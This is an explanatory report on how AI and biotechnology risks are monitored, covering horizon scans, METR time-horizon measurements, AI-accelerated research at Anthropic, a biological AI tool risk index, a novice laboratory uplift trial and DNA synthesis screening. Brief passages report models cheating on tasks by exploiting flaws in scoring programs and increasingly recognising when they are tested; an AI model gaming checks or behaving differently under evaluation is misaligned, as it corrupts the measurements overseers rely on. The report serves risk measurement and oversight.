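Three years is a long time between scans for AI. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, began its *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, which cover the use of AI in the life sciences. It plans to publish one every six months. Each scan draws on published literature, technical reports and the views of about 10 to 20 experts from universities, companies and policy, and a working group of specialists comments on the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back each time for continuity.

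These experts do not score or vote. A single author, Nikki Teran, combines their views with the literature, so the method is closer to a set of interviews than to Delphi. It is quick and preserves disagreements that an average would hide. But readers cannot see how many experts held a given view, or what the group would have concluded after hearing one another's arguments.

Teran (2026) consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, the first edition of the scan. Teran judged that the most transformative development was perhaps the linking of language models to biological design tools and laboratory robots. The main constraint was a shortage of good data. Within 6 to 18 months, Teran expected AI agents to become much better at analysing biological data, and systems to appear that design, test and refine molecules in a continuous loop. Safeguards that depend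 on a trained scientist noticing a suspicious experiment would fail if such systems ran in a laboratory with no scientist present. The experts disagreed about whether AI models trained on whole genomes were revolutionary or underwhelming, and about whether better data or better algorithms would do more for the field.

The second edition covered developments up to the beginning of April 2026, and Teran described the progress since the first as "steady, incremental". Several judgements had changed. Some experts now thought work on linking language models to outside biological tools had paused, perhaps because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. Laboratory automation had not brought the transformation some people expected. Concern about data had shifted from scarcity to ownership, because companies were training their best models on private datasets. This also makes it harder for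 outsiders to know what those models can do. Several experts wanted governments and companies to agree first on how much risk they would tolerate, since otherwise nobody can tell from a test result what to do.

Before the scan was published, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Teran added a closing section on "step-changes" in the most capable models. The term fits cybersecurity better than biology, because Mythos saturated the existing tests of finding software vulnerabilities, while both models made what Teran called "meaningful gains" on biological tests. Teran argued that a later model could make a similar leap in biological reasoning. The addendum also cast doubt on the reported pause, because on 16 April OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences with an add-on that links OpenAI's coding agent to more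 than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

So a judgement based on expert interviews was out of date after about two weeks. A shorter cycle would help only a little, because model releases do not follow a publication schedule. An open page that NTI revised after each major release might work better. The addendum was still the right decision, because without it NTI would have published a description of the field that the author knew was out of date. By late August 2026 NTI had listed only these two editions, and its six-month schedule puts the third near the end of the year.

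### The record of past scans

The best evidence on whether scanning works comes from conservation, where the annual scans go back far enough for early topics to be checked. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced each of the 15 topics from the first scan, in 2009, through the scientific literature and the news.

| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
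| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects, which is impressive given that few conservationists knew about them at the time. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar figure from health care, where a long-running Delphi exercise was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

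There are reasons to discount the conservation figure somewhat. William Sutherland led both the original scan and the review. Coverage in journals and newspapers measures attention, which can grow for reasons other than harm. The review also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of 15 topics chosen by a well-read graduate student would have done as well. A later paper also states the result a little more strongly. Sutherland and colleagues wrote that five topics "appeared to have had" widespread effects, while *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that the five "have become major global issues".

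According to Kemp and colleagues, the conservation scans identified microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before they captured public attention. These examples are all successes, so the six-year lead does not apply to a typical issue. It is also a lead only over the public, because somebody has to know about an issue to submit it, so specialists were already aware of all three. Six years is still a lot of time for a government that relies mainly on the news.

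Scans can also be useful because people act on them. Sutherland and colleagues report that American food-safety regulators learned partly from the 2012 conservation scan that "sterile farming" could harm wildlife. Scans of Antarctic science have guided national research spending. Wintle and colleagues are cautious about crediting scans with such effects. They say a 2013 scan raised the use of gene editing against invasive species but did not necessarily cause its later rise. The conservation series has continued, and BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* lists new AI tools among its 15 issues.

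### Scanning with software

Software can process far more documents than a panel can read. In the simplest form, keyword search, an analyst writes a list of terms, runs it regularly against databases of papers, patents, grants or news, and reads the results. This works for a risk that already has a settled name, but outsourced laboratories did not have one. Wintle and colleagues wrote about "biofactories" and "cloud labs", while Kemp and colleagues wrote about "cloud labs" and "services labs". A search for one of these terms misses documents that use only another. Broad terms bring in false positives, as they did in Jehn and colleagues' search.

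Text mining can find new trends without a list of terms to search for. A program counts every phrase in a large body of documents, year by year, and picks out those that are spreading unusually fast, or it groups papers by shared vocabulary or references and looks for new clusters. But the counts are tiny at the start of a trend, when a warning would be most useful. If 10,000 rare technical terms each appear in an average of four papers a year, with no real trend, about nine of them will appear in twelve or more papers next year by chance alone. An analyst who looks for terms that have tripled will therefore get about nine false alarms along with any real trends. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but detects real trends later.

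Language models can partly solve the naming problem by matching abstracts that describe the same technique in different words. They can also identify which of thousands of papers report a new capability, or propose issues as a panel member would. They sometimes present false information as fact, so a person has to check every item against its source. Because they learn from existing text, they are probably biased towards widely discussed ideas, which is a handicap when searching for ideas few people have noticed.

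All these methods depend on written sources that software can reach. NTI notes that new capabilities often appear in product launches and model releases before they reach peer-reviewed journals. Software can read those too, but not the unpublished work of a company that gives outsiders no access to its latest models. Wintle and colleagues had the same problem with Chinese bioengineering, much of which is unpublished or published only locally. People who work in these places know about this work and may describe it in general terms if someone invites them.

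It would be useful to test whether software identifies emerging issues better than a panel. A program could select 15 conservation issues from the literature as it stood in 2009, and its hits could be compared with the panel's. The test would be fair for keyword and text-mining programs, but not for a recent language model, because its training text describes what happened next. For now, software is safest to use at the start of a scan, where a bad suggestion wastes only the time the panel takes to reject it.

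### What panels leave out

The results of a scan depend heavily on who takes part. The 2017 and 2020 bioengineering lists differ substantially. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to new participants, a wider definition of bioengineering and changes in the research itself, but nobody can separate the effects of the three. They acknowledge that most of their participants came from rich countries, and that industry, policymakers and affected communities were underrepresented. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia did not attend the workshop, so they had no say in the final vote. Wintle and colleagues had particularly wanted someone from China in future scans, but China is not among the countries Kemp and colleagues list.

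Because panels prefer novel risks, their shortlists leave out some of the most serious ones. The 2017 panel excluded the danger from malicious small groups with growing access to resources because bioengineers were already discussing it widely. That is reasonable for a scan, which is meant to add to what people know, but a funder who reads the shortlist as a list of the greatest dangers will be misled.

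The panels were not especially good at finding novel issues. On average, 69 per cent of the 2020 participants had already heard of an issue on the final list, against 71 per cent for the shortlist, so the second scoring hardly selected for novelty. The organisers had secretly asked two of the 38 participants to propose more speculative issues. Those two proposed nine, of which six reached the shortlist and four made up a fifth of the final list. Their issues were only slightly less familiar than the others, which suggests that permission to speculate mattered more than unusual knowledge. The next scan could easily give everyone that permission.

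The largest gap in the evidence concerns the risks that scans miss. Sutherland and colleagues suggested in 2014 judging scanning by whether it reduces the share of emerging issues that nobody identified, but the ten-year review covers only the topics that the panel chose. A study of missed risks would start from those that a field now takes seriously and look for them in earlier scans. It could use the anonymised score-sheets that Kemp and colleagues published for their long list. If an issue is missing from the long list, the organisers invited the wrong people or asked the wrong question. If it is on the list but did not reach the workshop, it was lost in the first round of scoring, which took place without discussion. A longer shortlist would partly fix that problem.

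## Measuring what AI systems can do

A scanning panel can report that AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through a task on their own, are improving. Measuring how fast requires giving the same tasks to successive models and recording the results. There was less need for this until about a decade ago because, as Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, machines could not do things most people found easy, such as naming the object in a photograph, and those limits held for years. Models now catch up with new tests much sooner than people expect, so a model's lack of a dangerous ability this year is weak evidence that next year's models will lack it.

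### How METR turns tasks into a time horizon

The best-known indicator of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The indicator comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's procedure.

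METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of them self-contained and with a result that a program can check. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then gives the model tools, lets it attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple way to write the curve is

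P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human working time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Suppose that a model has a horizon of two hours and that b is 1. It then has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. The same model therefore has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only half an hour.

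A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This unevenness matters to risk analysts because a danger that depends on one particular skill can arrive well before or after they would expect from the average.

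The human times in this comparison come from METR's contractors, who start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's ordinary work.

### The series and its competing doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its series on a suite that had grown from 170 to 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that recalculation. Lee (2026) found the range shown for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's site in April and discussed it in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

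| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | About 30 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
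| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure reliably |

These figures depend on the method used to measure them. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and in April Lee put GPT-5's horizon at three hours. METR's switch to Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, made less difference, although two of five models scored significantly lower with it.

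METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the result depends on the start date. With all models since 2019, the horizon doubles every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89. Part of the faster recent growth comes from a change in the tasks METR uses. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which makes the line steeper. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

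Small differences in doubling time soon become large ones in the forecast. If a model has a 12-hour horizon and successive models double it every four months, the horizon would reach 96 hours after a year, which is well over two working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach about 39 hours, just under one working week. If it doubles every 89 days, it would pass 200 hours.

A single-number forecast for next year involves unstated assumptions about the starting point and the doubling time, and the starting point is the less certain of the two. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range, whereas assuming a doubling time of four months rather than seven changes the result after a year by a factor of about 2.5. With a four-month doubling time, the interval alone allows anything from 40 to 528 hours a year later.

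*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the recalculated series, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but they cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it takes a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

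Doubling an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, while the assumption roughly holds elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was at the bottom of the easier range, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how much models improved.

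### Hacking tests and a combined index

The time horizon averages over many skills, but a risk analyst may care about only one. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking with separate tasks, whose length it can track as METR does, and with a simulated 32-step attack. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute reported faster progress on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend. It put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at about four months.

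The simulated attack tests whether a model can complete a long series of steps. If every step has to succeed and each has the same independent chance, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent it completes them 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. In real attempts a model can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation shows why the share of complete attacks can rise from almost none to most within a few model releases while the underlying skill improves gradually. The average number of steps completed therefore gives better early warning, while the share of complete attacks is a closer measure of the harm. Neither gives the chance of a successful attack on a real company, because a simulated network has only the defences its builders gave it.

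Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does the opposite of the hacking tests and combines many benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run on a model) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method resembles the one behind many school examinations. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, each model an ability C, and the model's expected score rises with the gap between them:

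expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR fits the same kind of curve, but takes a task's difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the models' own scores. Epoch can therefore add hard new benchmarks as models master old ones, so long as some models have taken both.

Points on the index have no meaning outside it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, a rise of 15 points in a year would mean a doubling every four months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its own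 suite. The conversion comes from models that METR could measure, so nobody knows whether it holds beyond that range. A risk analyst can use the index to see whether general progress has sped up or slowed down, but not whether any particular danger has grown.

### When AI does AI research

Extrapolating a trend line assumes that the pace of research stays roughly constant. This may fail if AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement when each generation of models speeds up the next. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard how much AI is accelerating AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the researchers checked and revised it.

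Analysts fear that AI progress could speed up AI research itself. If, hypothetically, each "year's worth" of progress made research 1.5 times as fast, the first would take 12 months, the next 8, then 5.3, then 3.6, and the total would never exceed 36 months, however many were included. Real research would hit limits long before progress became unlimited, perhaps because ideas get harder to find or experiments need more computing power. A doubling time fitted to past data would still be a poor guide, because it would reflect the change only after several short cycles.

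Developers have the data to see changes in the pace of AI development first. In a September 2026 post on measuring that pace, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own Claude models to make the ratings, so they were not independent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, but this is a measure of effort and only weak evidence of results. OpenAI also argued that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators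 of recursive self-improvement.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

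The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which the company can calculate for unreleased models. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the model's technical report, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Public models alone would have shown a smaller acceleration.

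There are several reasons to think 1.9 is too high. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. In Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*|

In a podcast transcript, the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and after allowing for that he also gets about 1.4. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster, but this does not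 rule out other kinds of spending as an explanation. Its staff say that the evidence Anthropic redacted made them take the higher figure more seriously, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. The two numbers could be consistent if AI sped up only part of the work. If AI made half the work on a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

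Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at a doubling of its research pace. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. A measurement with a confidence interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 could not have settled whether the true figure was just under or just over 2.

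### Where the measurements break

AI models are outgrowing the tests used to measure them. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January update raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, there was little evidence of where its limit lay, so the upper end of the interval for the task length it could handle reached 66 hours. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

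Scores also depend on how evaluators count cheating. Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 day-long tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on 4 of those 12. Its success rate is 60 per cent if they count those 4 runs as passes, 40 per cent if they count them as failures and 50 per cent if they discard them. The model's horizon is then longer than a day, shorter than a day or exactly a day, although its ability is the same in each case.

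Developers also have reasons to train for the tests. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have competed over time-horizon scores, and investors study the chart of these scores closely. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly recognise tests, which casts further doubt on the scores.

The largest doubt is whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. Naam compared the benchmark with data Google and OpenAI published on their staff's tasks. With an 80 per cent success rate, agents managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whom the agents are compared with, because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, but that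 would not explain all of it.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest faster progress. Agents succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, against 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The task length at which they succeeded 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Both findings can be true if agents improved more at long tasks than at doing short ones reliably. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs reliability, but an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed once may not, so horizons measured at lower success rates are often more relevant to misuse.

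The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

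### New tasks and outside evaluators

METR has responded to saturation with harder, messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, updates its measurements with much longer tasks and some whose results a program cannot check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff rated none of them as clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness in judgement matters for forecasts of self-improvement, because choosing what to research also takes judgement. Human scoring is slow, though, and reviewers can disagree.

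Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators keep secret, refresh every month or generate on demand, so that developers cannot train on them. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and requires no tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, the company published how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity changes smoothly and never runs out of difficult text to predict, but companies would have to use the same text for their figures to be comparable, and it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining.

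Outside evaluators can check developers' claims, but on terms the developers set. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models, and it gets free computing credits from the major AI companies. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what is speeding up AI development would help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His argument has some force, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would be most useful for judging the risk. A government evaluator with legal access could read that evidence without publishing it.

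Few governments are ready to measure what AI systems can do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies comply. Until that changes, most governments will depend on a few outside testers and on the developers' own figures.

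## Monitoring biotechnology and outbreaks

Starting a pandemic deliberately requires know-how, materials, and a disease that spreads from person to person. Monitors can therefore look for biological threats in AI tools that supply know-how, purchases of synthetic DNA, and early signs of infection. They can detect natural outbreaks, and most accidents in legitimate laboratories, only once people are infected.

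### An index of biological AI tools

Besides chatbots, biology researchers use specialised AI tools that design proteins, predict how a mutation would change a virus, or plan experiments. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to identify which of these tools governments should worry about. Zakaria (2026) explained in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* how the team built the index.

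For its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND first defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. It judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses. It assessed how mature and available each tool is and how its capabilities could help someone cause harm. It then combined these assessments into a composite score and used it to sort the tools into three groups by how urgently someone should act. RAND placed 28 tools in the two higher groups, which leaves 29 in the lowest.

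| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23 per cent |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26 per cent |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51 per cent |

A weaker tool that anyone can download may be more urgent than a very capable one that only its developer can run. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on Bengio and colleagues' report, states that 8 of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5 per cent) are fully open source. Developers cannot recall a tool once people have copied it. The notes also report that only 3 per cent of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards.

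The 23 per cent figure covers 57 tools that the team selected partly for their capabilities, so it is a poor guide to biological AI in general. If none of the other 1,074 tools deserved a red rating, about 1 per cent of all the tools found would be red. A red rating may also overstate what a tool can do in practice. Teran reports that, in new evaluations, biological foundation models (large, general-purpose models) are still unreliable on cases unlike their training data, particularly when they predict the effects of viral mutations.

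Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders cannot check individual ratings because the index does not disclose which tools were finalists. There is a good case for this secrecy, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But a developer whose tool is wrongly rated or wrongly left out may never find out.

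A more serious weakness is that the index scores tools one at a time. Zakaria warned that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan, or builds it into an agent that runs and refines designs automatically. Three tools that are not rated red individually might deserve a red rating when combined. AI companies are considering the same problem through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in July 2026.

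The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so an edition every two years would miss many important tools until they were in wide use. RAND is developing a continuously updated version, the Risk Index Observatory. It plans to search the web automatically for new tools and use a language model to read their technical descriptions and help choose which ones experts should examine. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get more detail. Developers would also be able to use a calculator to estimate a tool's risk from its characteristics before release. Like other scanning software, the observatory will still miss tools that companies keep private.

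### Do language models help beginners in the laboratory?

A capable AI tool adds to the danger only if it lets people do something they could not have done with a search engine. Researchers call this added ability uplift, and most studies have measured it with written plans or quizzes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested beginners in a real laboratory.

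Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

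The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The models helped most clearly with growing cells, where 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and did so about six days sooner. This difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

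With so few successes, the main result is weak evidence in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, or roughly 14 people against 31. The experts and superforecasters they surveyed also overestimated success, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant about nine or ten successes instead of five, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

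After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together to get more information from the data. It estimated that language models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models might therefore have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though the analysis gave an 86 per cent probability of some benefit. Because the analysis was not planned in advance, it deserves less weight than one that was. The estimate for a single task also cannot be multiplied to get the effect on several tasks together. For the three central tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a factor of 1.3.

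Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, though few finished. A study that records only final success would miss this early sign that barriers were falling.

The results are hard to reconcile with the models' scores on written tests. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often cannot. Some of the skill is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice.

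These results don't set an upper limit on what models released in 2026 can do. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and every other model was older or arrived even later. Participants struggled most where the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. Teran reports that, on one set of biology tests, OpenAI's later GPT-Rosalind improved most over an earlier model in a closely related skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

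The trial's participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they were beginners working alone in four-hour sessions, while a real group might include someone with training. According to Teran, Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their own April 2026 models give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not expert-level help with novel catastrophic weapons. By late 2026 no comparable laboratory trial with that year's models had appeared.

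Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and companies released several new models in between. Trials like this one can correct the impression that written tests give, but their results cannot be up to date. Repeating a smaller trial every six months with the same tasks would show a trend, which one large trial cannot. The smaller trial would need easier tasks, or more time for each person, so that enough participants succeeded for a change to be visible.

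### How suppliers check orders for DNA

Many biological projects need custom DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, the supplier uses software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. If either check raises a concern, a member of staff investigates and can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it.

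Most flagged orders are legitimate, because researchers who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need parts of dangerous pathogens. If suppliers receive a million orders, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless orders, staff must investigate about a thousand flagged orders, of which at most one is malicious. Looser criteria would miss more malicious orders, while stricter ones would increase costs and delays for legitimate scientists. This is partly why suppliers need to check customers as well as use software.

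Nucleic acid screening grew out of concern raised in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. By the middle of that decade, private organisations had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The paper describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

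In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the usual screening software failed to recognise the DNA that codes for them, even though the proteins were predicted to keep their harmful structure. Critics of Senators Cotton and Klobuchar's bill later pointed out this weakness. Zakaria reports that the finding led to updated detection methods. This went well because the researchers wanted to fix the weakness and the software's developers could act on the result. But design tools will continue to improve, and an update can be tested only against the designs available at the time. Teran describes proposals to screen for what a sequence would do, regardless of what it resembles. That is much harder, because predicting biological function from sequence is still an open research problem.

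Screening is also one of the few areas of biosecurity with measurable targets. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) to screen orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out both goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, along with the goal of keeping DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

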